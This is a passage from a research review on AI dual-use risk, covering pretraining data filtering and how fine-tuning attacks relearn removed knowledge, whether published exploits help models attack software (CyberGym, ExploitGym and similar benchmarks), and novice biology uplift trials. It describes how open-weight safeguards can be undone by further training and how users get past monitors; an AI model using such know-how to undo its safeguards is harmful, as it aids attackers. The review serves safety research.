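If filtering leaves a model ignorant but quick to learn, a developer could try to make it a slow learner on the forbidden subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, do this by using some of the removed documents against the model. At every fiftieth step of ordinary training, they also add the gradient for removed text to the weights instead of subtracting it. In simplified form, the update is

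θ(new) = θ(old) + cη ∇L(removed text; θ(old))

where c sets the strength of the push. This makes the model worse at predicting the removed text. Ordinary training on the filtered corpus continues in between, and limits the damage to other abilities.

Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as a harmless stand-in. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. This took three times as much text as after filtering alone at 113 million parameters, and 20 times as much at about 1 billion. The method also slightly increased the model's loss on general text and hurt its performance on biology questions somewhat more than filtering alone did.

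Models trained with DETER needed twenty times as much text to catch up, but that is still only about 2 million tokens, or perhaps a few hundred research papers. After filtering alone, models caught up in about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. That is too little text to learn medicine from, so they probably learned mainly how medical papers sound. In longer attacks, the DETER models remained worse at medical questions than the filtered ones, even after both had passed the target for predicting papers. DETER may therefore protect knowledge better than the 2 million tokens suggest.

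### Keeping a subject where it can be deleted

Another approach leaves the dual-use text in the corpus but confines what the model learns from it to parameters that the developer can delete. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a small part of the network for the restricted subject. For documents labeled with that subject, they set the gradients of all other parameters to zero, so only the reserved part learns from them. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

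This approach is less sensitive to labelling mistakes than filtering. If a filter misses a document, the whole model learns from it. If the model has a reserved part, missed documents tend to change mostly that part, since it already handles the subject. When Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model, their method kept working better than filtering as the share of unlabelled Spanish text increased.

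One test used reserved parameters to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore it, compared with 85 million after a weak filter and 92 million after a strict one. After a standard *unlearning* method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, 13 million were enough. The reserved parameters made labelling mistakes less harmful but did little more than filtering to slow relearning. They also made training on general knowledge about 6 percent less efficient.

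*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects with a method called GRAM. The researchers gave a model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. The developer could give one version to a vetted virology laboratory and another to the public, or delete the modules before releasing the weights.

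GRAM closely matched filtering at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and did considerably better than filtering when the researchers left half of the training data unlabelled. An unfiltered model would need 60 percent of its training to reach the GRAM model's loss on the removed subjects, and 85 percent to reach the filtered model's, where a lower figure means better removal. Neither figure is close to zero, because a model can predict much of a virology paper just by knowing English and general science.

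Roland and colleagues tested relearning with only about half a million tokens, and they expect a more determined attacker to recover some of the knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the same work, says the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never use it.

The amounts of text needed for relearning differ enormously between these studies:

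| Study | Largest model fine-tuned | Subject left out | Text needed to catch up with an unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion parameters | Medicine | 0.1 million tokens after filtering alone, 2.1 million with suppression |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 85 to 92 million tokens after filtering |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Dual-use biology | not reached after 305 million tokens |
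| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | up to 1.4 billion tokens |

Most of this variation probably comes from what counts as catching up. A model can easily relearn to predict the style of a medical paper, but relearning to answer exam questions about rare facts is hard. A claim that a filter resists tampering therefore means little unless it specifies the test the attacker has to pass.

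### An argument about whether to filter at all

Further training takes some effort, but an attacker doesn't need it if the model can do without the missing text. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, made roughly this argument in a post on X about why the company decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons.

Wei grants that filtering is attractive, because if a model didn't know about a dangerous subject, nobody would need to worry about users tricking it or thieves stealing its weights. But he reported that removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results, and making it work would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to become less useful as models do their own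 research with search tools. Anthropic prefers classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers.

*Deep Ignorance*'s lead author, Kyle O'Brien, replied in 2026, speaking for himself. He welcomed the account but wanted more evidence before changing his mind. He asked how carefully Anthropic had built its filters, which tests it had used, and whether it had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He said his team had avoided most of the damage to ordinary biology knowledge by replacing the removed documents with extra copies of harmless biology texts. He also pointed out that a company with a closed model can debate the trade-off because it has other safeguards, whereas an open-weight model has almost none that an attacker can't remove.

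### How small is a small effect?

O'Brien's complaint about missing evidence is partly right. Anthropic did publish one filtering experiment, by Chen and colleagues, with a fairly narrow filter. The score dropped by 2.9 percentage points, which was a third of the above-chance score, and someone could fairly call that either encouraging or small. Wei gave no figures, so his post may describe newer and worse results, or similar results in gloomier terms. The broad filters he mentioned are harder to assess because readers have no numbers for them.

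The protein models are one counterexample to the claim that narrow filters do little. Maiwald and colleagues' narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11 percent of the database. Their broadest filter removed about 42 times as many entries but worsened the 650-million-parameter model's predictions of viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much, so a small, well-chosen set of data accounted for most of the effect on that model.

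The same may not be true of text about weapons. A database records which virus each protein comes from, so the researchers could sort the entries almost perfectly. Web pages have no such record, and a journal article that never mentions weapons may contain the same facts as one that does. Proteins from one virus are also often poor substitutes for those from another, while textbooks repeat much of the same material. Wei's claim about narrow filters is therefore plausible for text, and Chen and colleagues' result is consistent with it.

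### Who loses the science?

Wei and O'Brien seem to have different users in mind when they consider how filtering affects science. The small effect of filtering on general exam scores in *Deep Ignorance* supports O'Brien. But a virologist would notice the missing virology papers long before a student did. Black and colleagues raise a similar worry about DNA models, since a model with little information about viruses can't help much with designing vaccines during an epidemic. Extra copies of general biology texts would not replace that specialised knowledge.

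O'Brien more or less accepts this. He suggests giving the public a filtered model, which might be useful up to about the first year of a PhD, and training a second version on the removed material for scientists who register. This plan works only if a filtered model can learn the missing subject efficiently. That efficiency helps a company that keeps its weights private, but it lets anyone build the second version if a company publishes its weights.

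His point about open weights is the strongest in the exchange. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without a classifier, so Wei's reasons for preferring a classifier to filtering don't apply to open-weight models. But these models, which most need filtering, are also the only ones where an attacker can freely undo it with more training.

### When the model can look things up

OpenAI's earlier work found that browsing substantially improved models' scores on tests of dangerous biology, so Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to browse. The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* showed that filtering also doesn't stop a model from using a paper it is given. Similarly, Maiwald and colleagues warn that filtering may do less to limit some newer protein models, which look up related sequences while they work.

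The usual objection is that the attacker could use the same search engine without the model. This is a good reason not to count every fact the model finds as its help. If someone can already find and understand the right papers, a filtered model with a browser mostly saves them time.

A model's explanations may be its most valuable help to someone who can't follow a technical paper, and filtering leaves the ability to explain largely intact. But the open-book test supplied the right abstract with each question, an advantage the models might not have in practice. A model that has never learned a subject may not know which terms to search for, or notice when a source is wrong. A fairer test would give filtered and unfiltered models the same search tool and the same long task, with no documents attached. If the filtered model did much worse, Wei's worry about search would be exaggerated.

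Filtering adds protection even when a developer has to monitor what its model looks up. Some people argue that it is then redundant, because the monitor could also catch dangerous answers that come from the model's memory. But users sometimes get past monitors, and when they do, a model that lacks the knowledge gives a less useful answer. With an open-weight model, the user chooses the search tool and nobody monitors it.

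### Working out the missing part

A capable model might still infer what the filter removed. Small experiments have shown that models can combine scattered hints into a fact that no document states. If models could easily do this for whole subjects, filtering should matter less as they grow, because larger models generalise better. So far, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models has instead widened with size for medical text, for viral proteins and for the dual-use subjects that Roland and colleagues tested up to 5 billion parameters.

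Roland and colleagues suggest an explanation. A small model improves on virology papers mainly by learning how English works, which it can do from any text. A large model has already learned that, so more of its further progress depends on learning virology.

The protein experiments also tested fairly directly whether a model can infer a missing subject from neighbouring ones. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, most of the damage at 650 million parameters was limited to those families, and data on the remaining viruses did not make up for the loss. The researchers see this as a reason to control access to the most dangerous data, since a model trained without it can't easily fill the gap.

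But training on permitted data could make up for some of what the filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations, all from non-viral proteins. Its average score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 percent of its original gap with the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead.

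A filtered model may also hold knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes tests of Evo 2 with *probes*, simple programs trained to read information from a model's internal state. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a summary of that work by Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), reports that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it. The developers had excluded the viruses concerned from the training data, so any such knowledge would have to come from related sequences or from ones that the filter missed.

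None of these experiments gave a model time to reason. They mostly measured how well it predicted the next word, a hidden letter or the effect of a mutation, and the largest model had only a few billion parameters. A current model can spend a long time working through a problem, and could rederive a step that follows from textbook chemistry even if no document in its training data described it. The widening gap shows that larger models don't automatically learn a subject missing from their data, but a much stronger model might still reconstruct parts of it when someone asks. Reasoning alone wouldn't recover arbitrary details, such as the service code of the Harlow safe. The model would have to look them up or find them by trial and error.

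### What developers say they leave out

Researchers who study filtering say it is already common. Shilov and colleagues list OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the developers that filter pretraining data, and Maiwald and colleagues cite Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. Lists like these can mislead because "filtering" may mean removing weapons information, or removing only sexual content and personal data, as Reflection AI did for Beam.

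OpenAI has been more specific about gpt-oss. *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the company as saying that it filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing filters from its earlier model GPT-4o. From this and the halved datasets, outsiders can tell roughly what OpenAI did, but not how much difference it made.

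One participant in the discussion of Wei's post claimed, without citing a source, that Anthropic had filtered some weapons information out of Claude Opus 4's training data, hoping to keep the model below the level that requires stronger safeguards. If the claim is true, the filtering wasn't enough to avoid those safeguards, which Anthropic applied as a precaution.

Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Goldman that AI companies keep pretraining details secret for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright claims. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," she said. To show that its filter works, a company would have to publish the share of text it removed, the subjects covered, and test scores for otherwise identical models trained with and without the filter. Without that information, readers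 can't tell whether a developer that says it filtered its data did something as thorough as the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* or something like OpenAI's halving of its biology datasets, which made no measurable difference.

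## Do published vulnerabilities and exploits teach models to attack software?

Most filtering experiments deal with biology or medicine, where detailed accounts of attacks are rare. In computer security, people publish them routinely, often to help defenders. Someone who finds a *vulnerability*, a flaw that could let an attacker make a program misbehave, usually tells the software's maker first. The maker then releases a *patch*, a code change that removes the flaw, and a short notice goes into a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Researchers may also publish a *proof of concept*, an input that triggers the flaw and typically crashes the program, or a working *exploit*, which uses the flaw to gain something, such as control of the machine. Players in hacking contests, called capture-the-flag competitions, post write-ups of how they solved the puzzles.

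*RedSage* (2026) describes a model built for security work. Its developers used a classifier to search FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages, for text about security. The classifier flagged about 125 million documents containing 90 billion tokens, about a sixth as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used to train each of their models. Most of it is presumably news, advice and documentation, and the developers kept only about 13 million documents after removing near-duplicates and narrowing the selection. A common technique probably still appears in thousands of them in varied wording, which is how models learn best, but an obscure flaw in one program may appear in only a handful.

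### Attacks made of text

An exploit is code, so a language model can write all of it. Real attacks still involve other work, such as finding targets and avoiding detection, but knowing how to carry one out brings someone much closer to doing it than with a biological attack, which also requires laboratory work such as keeping a cell culture alive.

A computer can also check immediately whether an exploit works. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used this principle to build *CyberGym*, a test based on 1,507 real flaws in 188 open-source projects. They compiled each program with extra checks that crash it when it misuses memory. An agent has to produce an input that crashes the unpatched version but not the patched one. No human has to grade the result, and the agent can use the same feedback to correct its mistakes and try again.

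Developers can also train a model by letting it attempt programming tasks and rewarding the attempts that pass automatic checks. The model may therefore get better at finding faults in code without reading more about attacks.

Defenders need most of the same skills as attackers. The 920 tasks in *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) require an agent to find a flaw, trigger it and then write a patch. A model that couldn't find and trigger flaws would be little use for patching them, so a developer who removes security knowledge from a model also makes it worse at defence.

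### Fifteen flaws and a public notice

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known flaws in open-source software. The agent had a terminal, a web browser and a search tool, and its program was only 91 lines long. When given the public description of each flaw, it exploited 13 of the 15 (87 percent) in at least one of five attempts. Without the descriptions, it exploited one (7 percent). Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, exploited none of the flaws even with the descriptions.

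The drop from 87 to 7 percent came from removing information from the model's context. Training data can't explain it, because Fang and colleagues used the same model both times. The descriptions seem to have helped GPT-4 exploit flaws as well as find them, because without the descriptions it identified the right flaw in a third of the cases but could exploit only one of those flaws.

Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and it exploited nine of them, along with all four of the older ones. So it could exploit a flaw without having learned about that particular flaw in training. Published exploits may still have taught it something, since websites had described the same general kinds of flaw for years. The evidence is also limited because there were only 15 flaws, and the agent could search the web, where it might have found more than the notice it was given.

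### What newer models can do

GPT-4 is long out of date, and so is the conclusion that models can do little without a description. *CVE-Bench* (2025) tests agents on 40 web application flaws, each with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10, and *CyberEvolver* (2026) collects the published results. In the original tests of March 2025, agents given no description exploited 8 or 10 percent of the flaws, depending on how attempts were counted. In February 2026, OpenAI reported 90 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex, also without descriptions.

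Other tests require more than one exploit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an agent has to carry out a sequence of steps. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges.

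*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on ExploitGym, which contains 898 known flaws. For each flaw, the agent gets a description and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to turn them into an exploit that runs its own code.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench, no description | 8 to 10% (March 2025) | 90%, GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) |
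| CyberGym, with description | 22%, GPT-5 (2025) | 74%, Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) |
| AISI's expert contest tasks | none solved before April 2025 | 73%, Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
| ExploitGym | 15 of 898, Claude Opus 4.6 | 157 of 898, Mythos Preview (May 2026) |
| "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10 attempts, early Mythos Preview | 6 of 10, newer version (May 2026) |

Several of these comparisons are rough. OpenAI used only 34 of the 40 CVE-Bench tasks, though GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored about 77 percent even if it had failed the other six. It also used the first version of the benchmark, and an audit later found problems with how that version measured success. The 40 flaws were public by March 2025, so a newer model may well have learned about them in training.

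The CyberGym figures have a different weakness. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) points out that an input can crash the old version of a program and not the new one without triggering the described flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, adds that the instructions don't make clear that the agent must use that flaw. Epoch AI considers the benchmark essentially saturated, meaning the best models score about as high as its errors allow.

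ExploitGym may understate what models can do. Its creators told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws can lead to the required kind of exploit, so Mythos Preview solved roughly a quarter of the solvable tasks. AISI's ranges, by contrast, are easier than a real attack because the networks are small and undefended, and the agent starts with access to them.

Even with these reservations, the improvement was very fast. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only a couple of months before Mythos Preview, and the amount of published writing about exploits can't have changed much in that time, so a growing supply of attack descriptions probably doesn't explain the tenfold rise on ExploitGym. The documents may still have mattered, though, because a stronger model may learn more from the same ones, as Chang and colleagues found when they compared models of different sizes.

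### Before and after the cut-off

A model that mostly recalls published exploits should do worse on flaws that became public after its training data ended. Wang and colleagues tested for this in four models, giving each the description of the flaw and the unpatched code.

| Model | Flaws published before the cut-off | Flaws published after it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
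| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and three of the four models did very slightly better on the newer flaws. This is evidence against simple recall, but it isn't strong, because the models solved so few of the newer tasks. Given these figures, GPT-4.1's true advantage on older flaws could be anywhere from about zero to eight or nine percentage points.

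Recall should matter most when the agent has no description of the flaw. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 without descriptions, and it succeeded on 3.5 percent of all the flaws and on five of the 142 newer ones, which is also 3.5 percent. Five successes are too few to prove much, but the matching rates don't suggest that the model relied on what it had read about the older flaws.

Tests of stronger models have left out the older flaws. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 *smart contracts*, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The contracts' flaws were all reported after January 1, 2026, the latest training cut-off of any model tested. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 in simulation, with eight attempts at each.

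*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 21 flaws in Microsoft Windows from January and February 2026. An "N-day" is a flaw that is already public but that many users haven't patched. The agents had no internet access, but they received the program before and after the patch, an analysis of the changes and Microsoft's public notice. Mythos Preview crashed the system with 18 of the flaws and turned eight of them into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control, at about $2,000 each. Claude Opus 4.8 caused crashes with 15 but completed no exploits.

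The models in these tests can't have remembered the flaws, but they did have help from new attack descriptions, because an attacker can learn a good deal from a patch and a notice. The results extend Fang and colleagues' finding with GPT-4 that a capable model can turn a new public notice into an attack.

Agents looking for flaws that nobody has reported also have no description to help them. Wang and colleagues had agents search 431 open-source projects without any descriptions, and confirmed 22 previously unknown flaws found with GPT-5 and seven found with GPT-4.1, including four found with both. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

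Carlini and colleagues prefer to test models on unreported flaws, partly because Mythos Preview referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases when they asked it to exploit known flaws in Linux. So a model will use what it remembers when it can, and its scores on old flaws may overstate how well it would do on new ones. Testing on unreported flaws rules out memory of the flaw itself, but a model may still recognise a familiar kind of mistake in unfamiliar code.

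### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic says it didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws. According to Carlini and colleagues, these skills emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching flaws. If that is right, removing attack descriptions from the training data would not have prevented most of the improvement.

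Anthropic is best placed to know how it trained the model. But Carlini and colleagues don't compare Mythos Preview with a version trained without security text, or say how much security text its corpus contained. A model that was "not explicitly trained" could still have learned from millions of notices, patches and write-ups in pretraining. Later in the post, Carlini and colleagues credit language models with "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs", and say that the techniques Mythos Preview combined were well understood even though the flaws were new.

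These statements are consistent if published material supplies the components of an attack and general ability lets the model choose and combine them. Ruis and colleagues found something like this for school mathematics, where models drew on many documents that showed a procedure and relied very little on documents that contained the answer. This explanation is still a plausible guess for exploits.

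In at least one case, an expert thinks Mythos Preview went beyond the published material. Seunghyun Lee helped create ExploitBench, a test based on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google Chrome. He and the developer of an existing exploit had once discussed a plan of attack but dismissed it as too complex. Lee says Mythos Preview carried out that plan without any public information on the specific technique, and produced a more reliable exploit than the known ones. He examined the attempt closely, but he can't know everything that was in the training data.

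Outside evidence supports Anthropic's claim about how good the model is more clearly than its claim about why. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, mainly in writing exploits. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better than earlier ones at finding flaws. Companies reported many more serious flaws after they got access to it, but they were also spending far more on the search, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

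### Taking the security text out

Roland and colleagues, who included cybersecurity among their subjects, are among the few to have removed this kind of text before training. They found a gap between filtered and unfiltered models in how well they predict text, but this doesn't measure how much worse a filtered model would be at attacking software. A model could be bad at predicting the wording of a security notice and still spot a mistake in a program, because it learned to read code from ordinary programs.

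Other groups have done the opposite and continued training finished models on security text. The models then did better on tests of security knowledge, so they learned something from the text. But the tests mostly cover facts about threats and known flaws, and an attacker cares more about whether the model can write a working exploit.

One advantage of using software in a controlled experiment is that a computer can grade the attacks, so researchers wouldn't need a proxy benchmark or a panel of experts. They could train two models on the same code and patches, but leave vulnerability notices, exploits and contest write-ups out of one model's training data. They would have to decide what counts as security text, since the history of almost any large program includes thousands of small corrections, some of which fix vulnerabilities.

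The main difficulty is that the experiment needs large models. On CyberGym, three 32-billion-parameter models specially trained for software engineering scored 2 percent or less. The models that university researchers can afford to pretrain are much smaller, and would probably score close to zero with or without the security text. They might solve enough easier contest puzzles to show a difference. Only a large developer could test the full range of attacks, and it would have to pretrain a powerful model twice.

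### People read the notices too

Human attackers have long learned from what defenders publish. They compare a program before and after a patch to work out what flaw it fixed. Xiao and colleagues give the examples of WannaCry, a 2017 attack that came 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used, and Citrix Bleed, a flaw for which a public exploit appeared about two weeks after disclosure in 2023. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 known flaws took a month or more to exploit.

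An attacker can run someone else's exploit without understanding it, so copying is more literal here than when people imitate physical attacks they have seen reported. But these cases don't show how many attacks would have happened without publication. To estimate that, researchers would have to compare similar flaws with and without public exploit code. A fair comparison is hard because people are more likely to write exploits for flaws in popular software, which attackers would target anyway. A count of attacks after publication would also include any that had started in secret beforehand.

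Defenders have good reasons to publish. Users need to know when a patch is urgent, and security teams need a way to check whether their systems are still vulnerable. A working proof of concept also helps to test the patch. Wang and colleagues identified 18 incomplete historical patches when inputs generated by AI agents still crashed the patched programs. If a notice comes without a proof of concept, other researchers have to reconstruct one. A study that Wang and colleagues cite found that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from public reports, and much longer without a usable proof of concept.

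Carlini and colleagues make a similar argument for the models themselves. *Fuzzers* are tools that feed programs random inputs until the programs crash. When fuzzers became widespread, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws. Attackers did, but defenders gained more. Google's OSS-Fuzz service alone has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run as well, though they think attackers could have the advantage in the meantime.

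Publishing a patch while keeping the exploit secret has given users some time to update, but Xiao and colleagues found that this protection is shrinking. For 18 flaws in the Firefox browser, they gave AI models the public code change but not the security notice or the maintainers' test for the flaw. Mythos Preview produced its first working exploit in under an hour and eight within about 12 hours, whereas the fixes had taken a median of 19 days to reach users in a new release. The exploits worked against Firefox's JavaScript engine on its own, without the browser's other defences, so a real attack would take longer.

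A model has not yet learned anything about a new flaw from its training data, but an attacker can paste in the patch on the day it comes out. A notice of the flaw may take months to reach a finished model through training, and by then many users will have updated. Filtering notices out of the training data would therefore not protect users in those first months, although removing older exploits might still make a model less skilled at using the patch.

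Knowledge from training could matter more for machines that rarely receive updates, such as industrial control systems and medical devices. A model might identify an old version of their software and describe, from its training data, a flaw that the machines' owners never patched. But an attacker who knows which version is running can also look up its flaws in the public CVE list.

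## Do people get further with a model than with the internet alone?

In an *uplift study*, some people attempt a task with a model and others attempt it with only the internet. Most of these studies so far have been in biology, where the main fear is that a model could replace the years of training a person would otherwise need.

### How an uplift study works

Most researchers recruit novices for these tests, but they define "novice" differently. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) accepted only people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. For the biology part of their trial, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college course in the subject and excluded anyone with a degree in it.

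The researchers then assign people to groups at random. If participants chose their own group, the more able or technically minded might pick the model, and they would probably have done better even without it.

The internet-only control group shows what people can do without a model. In 2023, Soice and colleagues ran a classroom exercise in which chatbots gave non-scientists dual-use information. As Gupta and colleagues point out, the exercise had no control group, so nobody knows whether a search engine would have helped the students just as much.

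Keeping a control group from using models takes some effort now that search engines put AI summaries above their results. Hong and colleagues blocked all known AI tools on the participants' devices and on the network. To prevent participants from getting help from other people, they also blocked email, messaging and posting on discussion forums, though participants could still read the forums. Four of the 76 people in the internet group later admitted that they had occasionally used AI tools, but excluding them didn't change any conclusion.

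Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, but the people who assess their work don't need to know. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, only two couriers knew who was in which group. They collected the laboratory samples and shuffled them before anyone assessed them.

Finally, researchers fix the main outcome in advance so that they can't measure five things and report the one that came out best. Hong and colleagues registered theirs before participants started work. After the trial ended, they lowered the pass mark for one task because participants had received too little material to reach the original mark. They made this change before learning which results belonged to which group.

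### One result, three numbers

Suppose 100 novices try to open a Harlow safe, 50 with a model and 50 with only the internet. In this invented trial, 15 people succeed with the model and 10 without it. Researchers could report the uplift in any of these ways:

difference = 15/50 − 10/50 = 30% − 20% = 10 percentage points

ratio = 30% / 20% = 1.5

odds ratio = (15/35) / (10/40) ≈ 1.7

The odds of success are the number of people who succeed divided by the number who fail. An odds ratio always makes an effect look larger than the plain ratio of success rates does, and readers often mistake one for the other. The plain ratio can mislead too, since a rise from 2 to 3 successes in 1,000 is a ratio of 1.5. Readers therefore need the internet group's success rate to judge a claim about uplift.

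### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest to test novices in a real laboratory. Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had 39 sessions of four hours each. In one group, 77 participants could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other 76 could use only the internet. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use models.

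The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were low-risk, and the tasks did not form a single process that could produce anything dangerous. Staff set the goals but did not provide methods or explain the equipment. Participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

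The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models succeeded at all three (5.2 percent), compared with five people without them (6.6 percent). The numbers of people in the table are calculated from the published success rates.

| Task | With models (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) | Ratio of success rates |
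|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 63 | 59 | 1.05 |
| Keeping cells alive | 53 | 42 | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 12 | 14 | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 | 9 | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the main outcome, where one or two people getting lucky could have changed which group did better.

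### What the trial could have missed

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95 percent interval for the ratio on the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the number of finishers to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues also calculated how often a trial of this size would detect a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, 9 or 10 of the 77 people would have finished, and the trial would have detected the effect only about 36 percent of the time. If models had tripled the odds, about 13 would have finished, and the trial would have detected the effect about 73 percent of the time.

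The researchers had expected much higher success rates, with about 14 people finishing in the internet group and 31 in the group with models. Experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted success rates of 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them.

The trial counts against this forecast if uplift is expressed as a difference, but not if it is expressed as a ratio. The predicted gain of 15 percentage points is well outside the interval for the difference, which runs from −9.9 to 6.9 points, but the predicted ratio of 2.25 is inside the interval for the ratio. The trial therefore gives good evidence that models of that generation would not have helped 15 more novices in every 100 to finish in eight weeks, though it can't rule out that they would have doubled a small completion rate.

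### Progress short of success

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 28 would succeed with models, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 52.

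This estimate is for a single task. For the whole core sequence, the same method gave 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than an analysis of the outcome they had registered.

They then divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. On 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the group with models than in the group with only the internet. A small early lead can show up in many of these comparisons, because someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. A fairer summary is the probability that models helped people get further, which they estimated separately for each task and which ranged from 81 to 96 percent.

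The clearest gain was in keeping cells alive. People with models succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded with models and 40 of 64 without them. The difference is statistically significant on its own, but it could be due to chance because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests.

Taken together, these results suggest that the models gave novices some help with individual steps. They are also compatible with no help at all.

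### The same generation of models at a desk

A trial published in the same month found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks done entirely on a computer. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. They could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all of which were also available in the laboratory trial.

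The researchers report that people with models were 4.16 times more accurate than people without them (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5 percent without a model and just over 17 percent with one, or about 3.4 times as high.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7 percent, novices without them scored 5.1 percent, and experts using the internet scored 22.2 percent. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the same groups scored 41.3, 10.4 and 31 percent, respectively. In routine molecular biology, experts scored higher than novices with models, at 32.5 percent against 25.3 percent.

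The design was less strict than the laboratory trial's. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned only the 47 participants with a scientific or technical background, who worked on the long design and programming tasks. The other ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered the shorter questions, alternating between having models and not having them. Comparing each person's results with and without models helps to allow for differences in ability, but the results on the shorter questions still depend on very few people, however many questions they answered.

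### Why the results differ

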